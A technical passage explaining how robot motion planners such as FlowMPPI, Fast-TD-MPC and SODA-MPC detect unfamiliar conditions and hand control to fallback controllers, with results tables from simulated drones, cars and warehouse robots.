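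They then tested the planner in sets of four rooms joined by narrow passages, which were unlike any of the training maps. The flow's samples still headed for the goal, and generally towards the passages, but most hit the walls.

### Making the surroundings look familiar

FlowMPPI's out-of-distribution score is −log p(h), where p is the density of encodings in the training data, estimated by a second flow. The score clearly separated the training maps from the new rooms. A version called FlowMPPIProject uses it to change the encoding rather than to raise an alarm. This step, called projection, adjusts h by gradient descent to reduce the sum:

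b × (−log p(h)) + L_flow(h)

The first term, weighted by the constant b, makes the encoding more familiar. The second is the training loss, but with the networks fixed and only h changing. The program draws sequences using the current h, calculates their costs on the true map, and changes h so that the flow produces low-cost sequences more often. It takes 10 of these steps at the start of a task and one more in each control cycle.

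For example, suppose a delivery robot has trained among round bollards and meets a wall with a gateway in it. Projection might move the encoding towards that of a row of bollards with a gap in the same place. The flow has learned to steer through such gaps, so more of its samples pass through the gateway. It doesn't matter if the encoding is wrong about the far end of the wall, because the robot doesn't need to go there.

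Projection worked best with both the familiarity term and the cost term. With 256 samples per step, the quadrotor reached its goal in the new rooms in 56% of trials without projection and 71% with both terms. The rate was 52% with only the familiarity term and 60% with only the cost term. An encoding can become more familiar while no longer representing the doorway that the robot needs. Projection is also designed to lower the out-of-distribution score, so a low score afterwards is not evidence that the samples are good.

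### Why the true map still sets the costs

The planner uses the altered encoding only to produce samples. It checks every rollout against the original map and adds 10,000 to the cost for each step in collision. If the altered encoding includes a gap that doesn't exist, some samples may go through a wall, but the penalty leaves them with almost no weight as long as a few others pass through the real doorway. If the planner also used the altered surroundings to calculate costs, the colliding samples could have costs just as low as the others.

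As in plain MPPI, this check can't help if every sample collides. It also relies on the map and the dynamics model. If the map leaves out a glass door or the model overestimates how well the robot brakes, the costs will be wrong however good the samples are. In their simulations, Power and Berenson gave the planner exact dynamics and an obstacle map, so they tested only the effect of better samples.

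Another design combines a learned path generator with a controller that treats collision avoidance as a constraint instead of a penalty. *Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) trains the generator on human demonstrations and uses MPC to follow and adjust its paths. It reports collision-free driving in several obstacle arrangements that were not in the training data.

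### How much projection helps

The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the robot reached its goal. In the first four rows, every planner had 512 samples per step. FlowMPPIProject used half of its samples for projection. iCEM is a version of the cross-entropy method whose noise is correlated over time. The last two rows cover simulated flights through three-dimensional scans of a real building.

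| Robot and surroundings | MPPI | iCEM | FlowMPPI | FlowMPPIProject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, disc obstacles (familiar) | 89% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Point robot, narrow passages | 29% | 59% | 75% | 77% |
| Quadrotor, spheres (familiar) | 57% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| Quadrotor, narrow passages | 11% | 47% | 72% | 83% |
| Quadrotor, scanned rooms | 83% | 92% | 87% | 97% |
| Quadrotor, scanned stairway | 32% | 58% | 50% | 85% |

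The narrow passages are difficult as well as unfamiliar. Plain MPPI uses no training data, and its success rate with the point robot also fell, from 89% to 29%, so only part of FlowMPPI's decline is due to distribution shift. Projection made almost no difference for the point robot but a large difference on the stairway, where FlowMPPI without it did no better than iCEM. A trial also counted as a failure if the robot ran out of time, so the number of crashes can't be determined from these figures.

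In *Learning and Inference for Adaptable Manipulation Planning*, Power (2023) repeated the tests with revised networks and several cost functions. For the quadrotor, projection raised the success rate from 36% to 90% in one arrangement of rooms, from 80% to 98% in another, and from 78% to 84% in a third. The rate rose from 44% to 58% on the scanned stairway and stayed at 94% in the scanned rooms. Power notes that the size of the benefit cannot be predicted without attempting the task. *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (2025) adds a fallback controller to FlowMPPI for flights in caves.

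Projection was also too slow for real-time control. Planning one quadrotor action took 136 milliseconds with projection, 76 without it, and 84 with plain MPPI, all longer than the simulation's time step. Power suggests that rewriting the Python programs in C++ might solve this problem. Moving obstacles are a harder problem because the planner encodes the map once and then improves the encoding gradually. It would need a new encoding each time a pedestrian moves, and a single adjustment per cycle may not be enough.

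### Keeping the old plan among the samples

FlowMPPI's half-and-half mixture limits the damage from a bad sampler, because at least half the samples don't depend on it. Im, Lim and Lee (2026) compared this mixture with other arrangements in *ProxPI*. In one test, they trained a policy to drive a simulated mobile robot across open space, then put an obstacle on the direct route. When MPPI centred all its samples on the policy's actions, the robot collided in all 50 runs. When half the samples were centred on the old plan instead, it collided once. Plain MPPI, which ignored the policy, had no collisions.

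If the planner centres every sample on the policy, it loses its progress at each cycle. Suppose the policy recommends driving straight, the best turning rate is 0.8 rad/s, and each MPPI update covers half the remaining distance to the best value. If the planner keeps its old plan, the turning rate goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. If it returns to the policy's action before each update, it gets 0.4 every time. More samples would make the estimate of 0.4 more accurate but would not move it closer to 0.8. In tests by Im and colleagues, neither more samples nor wider noise solved the problem for the mobile robot.

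Their own method, ProxPI, centres the samples on the old plan and adds a cost for departing from the policy:

S′ = S + α‖u − u_policy‖²

The policy then affects how the planner weights its samples without restricting where it searches. ProxPI avoided the obstacle in every run, but a large enough α pulls the robot back to the policy's bad route. Plain MPPI also solved this task, so the test shows the harm from a bad policy more clearly than any benefit from a good one.

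A mixture also wastes half its samples when the policy is wrong, which matters most when there are few samples. In a task where a four-legged robot had to rear up, the mixture scored 0.243 lower than ProxPI (on a scale from 0 to 1) with eight samples and about the same with 128.

### Planning only when the state is unfamiliar

A learned policy can also replace the planner most of the time, with a monitor to decide when planning is needed. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) introduces Fast-TD-MPC, which builds on TD-MPC2, a method that uses MPPI to plan with a learned world model. Fast-TD-MPC trains a small network to imitate the planner's actions. At each step, an encoder summarizes the robot's state as a list of numbers, and the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance between this encoded state and those the small network visited in earlier runs. If the distance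 is below a threshold, the small network chooses the action. Otherwise, the full planner does.

On the hardware used for most of the tests, the planner took about 26 milliseconds per action, the small network 0.4 and the monitor 0.2. The average computing time therefore depends almost entirely on how often the monitor calls the planner.

Goh and colleagues tested the system on 103 simulated tasks, such as walking, opening drawers and turning a key with a musculoskeletal hand. None involved navigating a mobile robot to a destination. They also repeated 102 of the tasks with five disturbances at once: sensor noise, action noise, sudden pushes, occasional extra forces and slightly altered gravity. The table shows results with the threshold at the 90th percentile of familiar scores. DMControl results are average total rewards, and the others are success rates.

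| Tasks | Planner alone | Fast-TD-MPC | Small network alone | Time per step, planner alone | Time per step, Fast-TD-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 820 | 785 | 623 | 27.3 ms | 6.5 ms |
| DMControl, disturbed | 616 | 586 | 405 | 27.2 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Meta-World | 84% | 85% | 87% | 26.9 ms | 12.2 ms |
| Meta-World, disturbed | 51% | 49% | 47% | 26.8 ms | 22.8 ms |
| MyoSuite | 40% | 37% | 35% | 35.5 ms | 22.6 ms |
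| MyoSuite, disturbed | 40% | 34% | 32% | 35.7 ms | 22.9 ms |
| ManiSkill2 | 65% | 32% | 19% | 45.9 ms | 16.0 ms |
| ManiSkill2, disturbed | 66% | 46% | 17% | 43.1 ms | 16.9 ms |

Without disturbances, the system was about 2.7 times as fast as the planner on average and lost less than 10% of its performance in three of the four groups. In ManiSkill2, which has only four tasks, the success rate halved. Lowering the threshold to the median familiar score brought the success rate back to 54% but saved much less time.

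The monitor responded to the disturbances. The share of steps that used the planner rose from 18% to 45% in DMControl and from 39% to 82% in Meta-World. Even without disturbances, the shares were well above the 10% that a 90th-percentile threshold would suggest, possibly because the planner takes the robot to states that the small network didn't visit when Goh and colleagues collected the familiar scores.

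They also compared the monitor with a fixed schedule that ignores the state. On undisturbed DMControl tasks, planning every fifth step scored 743 in 6.6 milliseconds, while the monitor scored 785 in 6.5. In MyoSuite, however, planning every tenth step achieved 40% in 6.6 milliseconds, which was better and much faster than Fast-TD-MPC. Under disturbance, planning every second step scored 577 on DMControl, close to the monitor's 586. The monitor is therefore most useful when only a few states need planning and it can identify them.

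Unfamiliarity is also an indirect sign that the small network needs help. In another version, Goh and colleagues counted a state as familiar only if the small network earned at least the planner's average reward at that point in the task. In MyoSuite, this version reached 39% in 15.7 milliseconds, because it called the planner less often in states the small network could handle.

### When the planner's model is unfamiliar with the state too

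Fast-TD-MPC assumes that the planner's world model still works in the states that the monitor flags. This assumption is often reasonable, because the monitor measures distance from the states that the small network visited, and the world model learned from a separate and probably more varied set. A push may put a walking robot in a posture that the small network never encountered but the world model can predict well. If the posture is new to both, MPPI will search among rollouts that may be wrong, and the monitor doesn't distinguish this case from the first.

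The disturbed Meta-World tasks show the limits of this approach. With the threshold at the median, the monitor called the planner on 99% of steps, but the success rate was only 51%, the same as for the planner alone. Some of the decline from 84% may have occurred because the tasks became harder for any controller, so the figures don't show how much the world model's errors contributed. The monitor also detects an unfamiliar state only after the robot has entered it.

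A passer-by might push a delivery robot into an unusual position on ordinary pavement. Calling the planner would make sense there, because the wheels still grip as the model predicts. On ice, the planner would take longer to choose an action and could still choose a bad one, because its rollouts are based on grip that the wheels no longer have.

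## Handing control to a fallback controller

When the planner's model is wrong, the robot can hand control to a fallback controller that doesn't rely on that model. The fallback might brake to a halt, drive slowly as if the wheels had little grip, or keep well clear of anything that moves. It is usually too slow for everyday use, so a faster learned controller drives in familiar conditions, and the robot switches to the fallback when the monitor's score passes a threshold.

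Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a form that combines an advanced controller that nobody can verify with a baseline controller that engineers have verified as safe. A decision module lets the advanced controller drive while the robot's state is "recoverable", meaning that the baseline controller could still keep the robot safe from there. Because of inertia, a robot one metre from a wall may be recoverable at walking pace but not at a run.

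An OOD monitor responds to unfamiliar conditions rather than closeness to danger. This helps when the model is wrong, because a decision module that relied on the same model would incorrectly predict which states are recoverable. But the monitor may raise an alarm too late for the fallback controller to help, or when the robot doesn't need the fallback.

An early example is *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017), in which a robot navigated from camera images with a neural network while an autoencoder checked whether each image was novel. When an image was novel, the robot switched to a safe, simpler behaviour. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster with the network than with this behaviour. The fallback also let the robot safely collect training data in new places, so that the network could take over there later.

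### A quadrotor in simulated caves

Ward, Paral and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments*, applied the design to FlowMPPI, the planner that gets its samples from a normalizing flow. Their monitor uses the same kind of score as FlowMPPIProject, based on how common the encoded map was in training, but the map covers only the 6 m cube of space around the drone. If the encoding is too unusual, a trajectory optimizer takes over. It works as follows:

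1. A search program finds the shortest route to the goal on a map, after enlarging the obstacles by the drone's radius.
2. The program grows a chain of spheres along this route, each until it touches an obstacle. Together the spheres form a corridor of free space.
3. The optimizer adjusts the route repeatedly until the drone can physically fly it and it stays in the corridor.
4. A tracking controller flies the drone along the result.

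Besides being more cautious than FlowMPPI, the fallback plans the whole flight rather than only the next 1.25 seconds, and it needs a map of the whole route.

Ward and colleagues used two simple environments and two based on laser scans from an underground robotics competition. They trained FlowMPPI in BLOCK, a large room with one obstacle, and tested it there and in PILLARS, a room of the same size with 23 pillars. They also trained it in TUNNELS, a network of mine shafts about 3 m wide, and tested it there and in CHAMBER, a large cavern with rubble and a ramp. They tested each method on flights between the same 100 pairs of start and goal positions in each environment. The table shows the share of flights that reached the goal and their average duration.

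| Environment | FlowMPPI | Fallback alone | Combination | Plain MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK (familiar) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s | 98%, 35 s |
| PILLARS (unfamiliar) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s | 93%, 37 s |
| TUNNELS (familiar) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s | 90%, 46 s |
| CHAMBER (unfamiliar) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s | 78%, 41 s |

Switching closed most of the gap in success rate between FlowMPPI and the fallback in both unfamiliar environments. In PILLARS, the combination averaged 3.0 m/s, close to the fallback's 2.9 and far from FlowMPPI's 4.7, so the fallback probably flew most of the time. In CHAMBER, it averaged 5.1 m/s, closer to FlowMPPI's 6.0 than to the fallback's 2.1, which suggests that the fallback flew less. The CHAMBER result is better for the monitor, because the combination came within two percentage points of the fallback's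 success rate in well under half the time.

The combination's results are less impressive when compared with plain MPPI. In PILLARS, plain MPPI reached the goal in 93% of flights and took 37 seconds on average, against 92% and 51 seconds for the combination. The learned sampler had caused most of the failures there, and removing it would have worked as well as adding a monitor and a fallback. In TUNNELS the two methods performed almost equally. The combination had a clear lead in success only in CHAMBER, where it reached the goal six percentage points more often but took 10 seconds longer. With 100 flights per method, a gap of that size could still be partly due to chance.

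In the results table, FlowMPPI's success rate falls 12 points from TUNNELS to CHAMBER and the fallback's falls seven. The paper's text swaps their TUNNELS rates, which exaggerates the contrast by making the drops 17 and two points. The introduction also gives the largest training environment the same dimensions as CHAMBER, although the table lists CHAMBER as unfamiliar.

The combination never quite matched the fallback alone. Ward and colleagues suggest that the monitor may have misjudged some situations, or that the fallback may fail more often when it takes over mid-flight. The switch often happened close to obstacles or in states hard to control. A fallback that flies from the start can avoid such states, but one that takes over later has to begin from wherever the learned controller left the drone.

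### Avoiding everywhere a pedestrian could go

SODA-MPC, by Contreras and colleagues, which uses ensemble disagreement as its score, has a fallback for unpredictable people. Its planner uses an optimizer that treats collision avoidance as a constraint, rather than sampling.

In normal conditions, ten small networks each predict a pedestrian's next position from the previous 14, and the car keeps at least 2 m from the average prediction. If the predictions differ too much, the planner stops using them and avoids the pedestrian's reachable set, which contains every place the pedestrian could be at a given time. The planner calculates this set from only the pedestrian's current position and an assumed top speed. At a top speed of 4.5 m/s, the set is a circle with a radius of 4.5 m after one second and 9 m after two. With the 2 m clearance, the car must plan to be at least 6.5 m from the pedestrian's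 current position one second from now.

In the simulations, the circle soon covers the full width of the 7.2 m road, so the car often can't plan a way past. The circle restarts as a point at the pedestrian's observed position each time the car replans, about five times a second, so the car can move on once the pedestrian has gone.

Contreras and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each method. In ten, the pedestrian followed a recorded path across the road. In the other ten, which they call "insurance fraud", the pedestrian crossed normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car at top speed. SODA-MPC had no collisions in either set. With normal pedestrians, the car got past in six of ten runs, compared with seven for a version that always relied on the networks. That version failed to avoid collisions when the pedestrian ran at the car. A version that always avoided the reachable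 set had no collisions but consistently failed to reach its goal.

These results support switching more directly than the cave flights do, because each half of the system failed in one of the two settings when used alone. But they cover only one pedestrian and one kind of abnormal behaviour, which changed abruptly and was easy to distinguish from ordinary walking.

The detector gave false alarms in 12 of 270 checks on normal pedestrians (4.4%), close to its conformal target of 4%. After the pedestrian began to charge, it flagged 210 of 230 checks (91.3%). All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change. There were ten such runs, so the detector must have missed both of these checks in every run and flagged every later one. The 91.3% therefore reflects a detection delay rather than a constant chance of missing the danger at each check. If the runs had been half as long, the same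 detector would have flagged about 83% of checks.

The earlier test on recorded city traffic used a larger forecasting network called Trajectron++. The detector flagged 13.9% of the normal paths and 211 of the 230 paths that Contreras and colleagues had altered to include a charge. The recorded vehicle couldn't react to the alarms, so the test couldn't measure their effect on collisions. Contreras and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback may be too conservative in dense scenes, and frequent false alarms would do the most harm there.

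### When an alarm comes too late

SODA-MPC raised the alarm at its third check, roughly half a second after the pedestrian changed direction. At its initial speed of 10 m/s, the car would have been about 27 m away then, and the two would have met in just under two seconds, so the car had time to respond. If the pedestrian had started charging from 8 m away, they would have met in about 0.55 seconds, and an equally accurate alarm would have been almost useless.

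The simplest fallback is to brake. If the robot moves at speed v, the alarm comes after a delay τ, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate a, then the distance it needs is:

stopping distance = vτ + v² / (2a)

A delivery robot with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 m/s² needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s and 3 m from 2 m/s. Averaging the score over a longer window increases the delay, τ. A delay of 11 steps, about the shortest in the detector comparison by Mittag and colleagues, is 1.1 seconds at ten checks a second, so a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel another 2.2 m before it began to brake.

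Alarms can be late in route-finding too. *MOON* (2026) tested robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. On two sets of routes, the alarm came a median of 13 and 21 steps after the robot left the right path, partly because the monitor averaged its score over a window. On the first set, the monitor raised an alarm in 527 of 1,839 trips, and 152 of those 527 would have succeeded without help. The recovery policy rescued 43.7% of the alarmed trips that would have failed (about 164) but spoiled 44.7% of those that would have succeeded (about 68). It helped overall only because most of the alarmed trips would have failed; with an even split, it would have done slightly more harm than good.

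*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies that act on images and instructions, recommends evaluating the monitor and the intervention together, because whether an alarm comes early enough depends on the available recovery controller and the time left. For example, a robot that can swerve has more time to respond than one that can only brake.

A monitor can also estimate directly whether recovery is still possible. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trained one for a walking robot that might be pushed. The robot switches to a balancing policy if the monitor predicts an unrecoverable fall or if its prediction is very uncertain. Under the hardest pushes, confident predictions of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be too late to stay upright but early enough to soften the fall. This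 kind of monitor has to learn to predict whether the robot can recover, so it can be wrong in conditions far from its training data.

### Keeping an escape plan available

SODA-MPC's normal mode does not require the car to stay in places from which its fallback can work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) changes the normal mode to add this requirement. Its method handles cases where a perception network suddenly produces wrong outputs, such as when a drone's obstacle detector fails in bad light.

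The method needs a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without the failed network. For a delivery drone, this could be every state in which it has landed in a field with its motors off. At each time step, the planner does the following:

1. It makes a normal plan towards the goal.
2. It makes a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set and uses only measurements that will still be reliable if the network fails, such as those from motion sensors.
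3. It requires both plans to begin with the same action.
4. It checks that the fallback plan stays safe under every disturbance and every perception error up to a chosen size.
5. The robot carries out the shared first action.

If there is no alarm at the next step, the planner repeats the process. If there is an alarm, the robot carries out the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step. It has already taken that plan's first action, so the remaining actions still lead to the recovery set. The planner calculated them while the network was reliable, so the robot doesn't have to make a new plan from a position estimate that may be wrong.

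In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road but could land safely only on either side. The planner kept the option of landing on the near side, slowed down, and switched to the far side once it found a fallback plan that reached it. Another planner, which looked for a landing place only after a failure, brought the drone down on the road. In a second simulation, the drone was landing by camera when its vision failed. The fallback-safe planner aborted the landing and flew up into open space, while a planner that assumed reliable vision crashed. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the detection.

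Sinha and colleagues tested a monitor and a fallback together on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a network to estimate the aircraft's position from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then added rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback braked the aircraft to a stop. They defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 m in position across the runway or 7 degrees in heading.

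They set the threshold to limit missed faults instead of false alarms, and took only the first faulty moment of each calibration run to keep the examples independent. If the calibration runs contain A faults and the designer chooses a risk level δ, the guarantee is:

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(A + 1) − D

D measures how much conditions at the first fault differ between calibration and use. It is zero if the robot meets the same mixture of conditions in use as in calibration, and the calibration uses the same controller with a supervisor that knows the true error. When D is zero, the guaranteed probability with 49 faults and δ = 8% is 90%. In a new kind of weather, D could be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

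After 100 calibration runs, Sinha and colleagues tested the aircraft in 900 more. The rate of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at risk levels down to 5%. At the 10% level, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have done so.

The guarantee also assumes that the motion model and the remaining sensors are accurate. It covers a camera that fails in rain, but it covers weaker braking on the wet runway only if the designer has included the longer stopping distance among the possible disturbances. A delivery robot driving on ice for the first time would have the same problem.

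The method uses robust MPC, which plans for the worst case, but the same idea could be used in a sampling-based planner. The planner could simulate a stop from the state that follows each candidate's first action, and add a large penalty if the stop ends in a collision. It would also have to check the averaged action.

### Preparing places to retreat to

Braking isn't always enough, because a drone can hover only until its battery runs out and a robot halfway across a road needs to get to the kerb. The fallback then has to choose a destination in surroundings that its designers may never have seen. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which uses large models trained on text and images to choose the destination.

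These models are too slow to consult in an emergency. On the drone used in the tests, one took 5.8 seconds to suggest landing places. FORTRESS therefore does the slow work during normal flight or before it:

1. Engineers describe a general strategy in words, such as landing on an empty flat roof.
2. A vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image, and the program converts them to positions on the map and stores them.
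3. A reasoning model lists broad kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
4. A text-embedding model turns these phrases, and descriptions of scenes known to be safe, into lists of numbers. The program then sets a threshold for how closely a new scene may resemble each danger.

When a monitor raises an alarm, a route planner searches for a path to one of the stored places. An object detector describes what is near each point on the way, and the planner avoids points whose descriptions too closely resemble a danger. FORTRESS can also recognize hazards that arise only from a combination of objects. For example, a ladder and a person may each be safe to pass, but a person on a ladder is at risk of injury. If the planner can't find a safe path, it tries another destination.

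Checking a description took 0.011 seconds, and planning the route took 1.28 seconds on average. Ganai and colleagues call this real time, but a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel more than 6 m during planning, so it needs to hover or follow some other short-term plan until the route is ready. Fallback-safe MPC already has an escape plan when the alarm triggers, but its designers must define the recovery set in advance.

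Accuracy in recognizing danger depended heavily on the embedding model. The table shows the balanced accuracy of three embedding models on two artificial sets of descriptions and on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction.

| Embedding model | Boat | Road vehicle | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |

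The model that performed best for the real robot performed worst on both artificial sets, so a designer would have had trouble choosing it in advance. It caught only 82% of the dangerous scenes. o4-mini, a slower reasoning model, caught all of them when asked about each scene, but it also rejected 30% of the safe ones.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced successful and safe landing plans more often than two earlier methods, and it also ran on a real drone in flight. Ganai and colleagues tested it only with fixed destinations and fixed-size danger zones, leaving moving goals and changing conditions, such as wind or slippery ground, to future work. The system depends on a separate monitor to trigger the fallback.

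Other systems choose the response based on what went wrong. *Fare* (2025), a framework for robots that navigate by camera, identifies the part of the image that caused the failure and uses it to guide the recovery. A blocked lens and a person stepping in front of the robot may both look unfamiliar but call for different actions. When no recovery passes the safety check, *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, brakes without the assurance it gives to manoeuvres it has checked.

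### Handing control back

Fallback-safe MPC never returns to normal operation after an alarm, which suits an aircraft that can wait on the runway for help. A delivery robot that stopped permanently at every alarm would need frequent rescue, so it needs a rule for handing control back to the normal controller. If it does this as soon as the score drops below the threshold, a score that hovers around the threshold will cause chattering, where control switches between the two controllers every few moments. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes how rapid switching can make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

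Hysteresis reduces repeated switching by using two thresholds. For example, the fallback might take over when the score rises above 3 and give up control only when it falls below 2, so a score that wanders between 2.8 and 3.2 causes one switch instead of many. A minimum dwell time also reduces switching by requiring the robot to keep the same controller for a set period. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that a short dwell time can still allow too much switching, while a long one makes the system slow to respond. For safety, the dwell time should delay only the return to the fast controller, not the switch to the fallback.

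The rule can also look ahead. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) returns control only if a new alarm is unlikely for at least m steps. Part of its condition is:

h ≥ m · η · |rate of change of h|

Here h measures the safety margin and η is the length of a time step. Suppose the margin is 0.5 metres and is changing by 1 metre per second, with steps of 0.1 seconds. For m = 10, the margin must be at least 1 metre, so the fallback stays in control. The paper's rule is based on rough judgement because an early return doesn't affect safety in its design, where the decision module will switch again in time. This reasoning doesn't apply to an OOD monitor, which may take another second or more to detect that the conditions are still unfamiliar.

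The fallback can also hide the problem that triggered it. Suppose a robot skids on ice, its prediction errors rise, and the fallback slows it to a crawl. At that speed the wheels hardly slip, so the errors fall and the monitor returns control. The robot speeds up and skids again. Two thresholds and a short dwell time would slow this cycle but not stop it. A better rule might keep the fallback in control until the robot has left the icy stretch, or let the fast controller return only at a lower top speed.

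Switching controllers can also be hazardous, because a sudden jump in the commands may jolt the robot. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead uses a weighted average of the two controllers' outputs and shifts the weights gradually. This works best when the controllers roughly agree, because averaging a left turn around an obstacle with a right turn can steer the robot straight into it, as can happen when MPPI averages its samples.

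*Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (2026) combines several of these measures in a supervisor for drones that lose their visual position estimate. The paper adds the supervisor to three existing controllers, including one based on MPPI, without retraining them. If the drone has been holding still when the estimate returns, it settles for up to three seconds and then gradually returns to normal control over at least three more. If the outage lasts more than 12 seconds, the supervisor treats its recovery options as exhausted.

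### Protective stops on warehouse robots

Warehouse robots have a simpler fallback that doesn't depend on learned models or OOD scores. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for driverless trucks, covers both autonomous mobile robots and older automated vehicles. It defines a protective stop as a "safety-related stop function initiated by a protective device". The device may be a pressure-sensitive bumper, which sends a stop signal on contact, or a "virtual bumper", which detects people and objects without touching them. A typical virtual bumper is a laser scanner that monitors one or more zones around the vehicle. When something enters a zone, the vehicle can slow down, change its path or stop.

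The protective stop triggers when the scanner detects an object, whether or not the object looks familiar. If the robot's camera network fails to recognize a worker in an unusual costume, the scanner can still detect a body in the zone. The stop can therefore work even if the planner, the monitor and the learned fallback all fail. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), published in the trade magazine EHS Today, Michael Bearman argues for keeping AI out of this role. The learned components can then be used to avoid needless stops.

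The standard also covers the return to normal operation. It defines an automatic restart as one without outside input, and notes that the truck starts only after the conditions that stopped it have cleared. Checking that they have cleared is easier than checking whether conditions are familiar again, because the scanner can measure whether its zone is empty.

A protective stop depends on how well the robot can brake, which depends partly on the surface. In a warehouse, the operator can control the surface. ISO defines the floor as level, smooth and prepared, treats the condition of the operating zone as important for safety, and includes requirements for preparing it. Outdoors, the distribution shift may be a change in the surface itself. If friction alone limits braking, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs about 0.2 m to stop on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.6, but about 1.15 m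 on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. A detection zone sized for the higher-friction surface would be too short on ice, even if the scanner worked perfectly.

The standard doesn't cover the additional hazards of trucks intended for public zones, and refers readers to a separate standard for those. A sidewalk delivery robot can use the same kind of scanner, but its designers can't assume trained staff, marked routes or a dry concrete floor.

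## When the planner simulates with a learned world model

Most of the planners described so far calculate the robot's motion with a few equations or a small network, and take the obstacles from a map. A world model replaces both with a simulation learned from recorded experience, often directly from camera images. An encoder compresses the current image into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and other networks estimate the reward or the chance of failure in each state. To plan, MPPI encodes the current image once and runs every candidate action sequence through the dynamics network.

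The monitor must judge predicted states as well as the current image, because the image may show an ordinary pavement while some of the candidates lead to places or movements absent from the training data. Predicted states have no outcome yet to compare them with, and one can even look familiar because the prediction is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must keep out of a rectangular area, with training data that never show the car inside it. Given actions that drove the car into the area, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A planner that relied on this prediction would treat the area as harmless.

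### Charging for disagreement

The usual remedy resembles a terrain penalty, but it applies to the whole simulation. Designers train an ensemble of dynamics networks and add the spread of their predictions to the cost of each rollout:

cost = predicted cost + λ × average disagreement along the rollout

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not MPPI's temperature. Suppose two candidates have predicted costs of 8 and 10 and average disagreements of 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 5, their costs become 11 and 10.5, so the planner now favours the second. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes MOPO, which applies the same idea to policy learning by subtracting an uncertainty term from the reward of each predicted step.

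Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, set out the reasoning behind such methods. Suppose a policy would earn a return η in reality and η̂ according to the model. Then:

η ≥ η̂ − C

The model can overestimate the return by at most C, which grows with the length of the rollout and with the worst mismatch between model and reality where the robot uses the model. Shorter rollouts reduce C but leave out the later consequences of the robot's actions. Keeping rollouts where the model is accurate also reduces C. Nobody can measure the mismatch in advance, so designers use the disagreement between networks instead. They assume that networks with enough capacity will agree only where they are right.

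Frauenknecht and colleagues end uncertain rollouts early instead of penalizing them. A rollout stops when either the uncertainty of a single step or the accumulated uncertainty is too high. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional nonlinear MPC controller. A related method led to about 100 times fewer failures during training than approaches that only limit the expected number of failures. Both methods use the model to train a policy, and their models predict a few physical quantities, such as positions and speeds. Frauenknecht and colleagues leave image-based models to future research.

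Planners already use similar penalties in latent space. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) runs MPPI in a learned world model and penalizes disagreement between critics at the end of each rollout. Critics are networks that estimate the total reward still to come from a given state. The paper cautions that their disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty, not a calibrated estimate of their error.

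### A navigation test in which the penalty backfired

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested the disagreement penalty in simulated navigation. A robot crosses a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its lidar (laser scanner) measures distances in 32 directions up to 5 m, but the robot doesn't directly observe how the obstacles move. The planner samples 50 candidate action sequences of 10 steps each and carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost. The cost is the sum of the distance to the goal at the end of the rollout, a small penalty for large actions, and λ times a risk term.

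Wang kept the world model and the planner the same and compared four risk terms:

- **Disagreement:** the average spread of the model's predictions along the rollout.
- **Lidar distance:** the shortest distance to an obstacle along the rollout, with the obstacles held at their currently observed positions.
- **Time to collision:** the number of steps before the rollout comes within 0.4 m of an obstacle.
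- **Collision predictor:** a small network that Wang trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, labelled by whether a collision followed.

The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision. Every setting used the same starting positions, goals and obstacle layouts.

| Weight λ | Disagreement | Lidar distance | Time to collision | Collision predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
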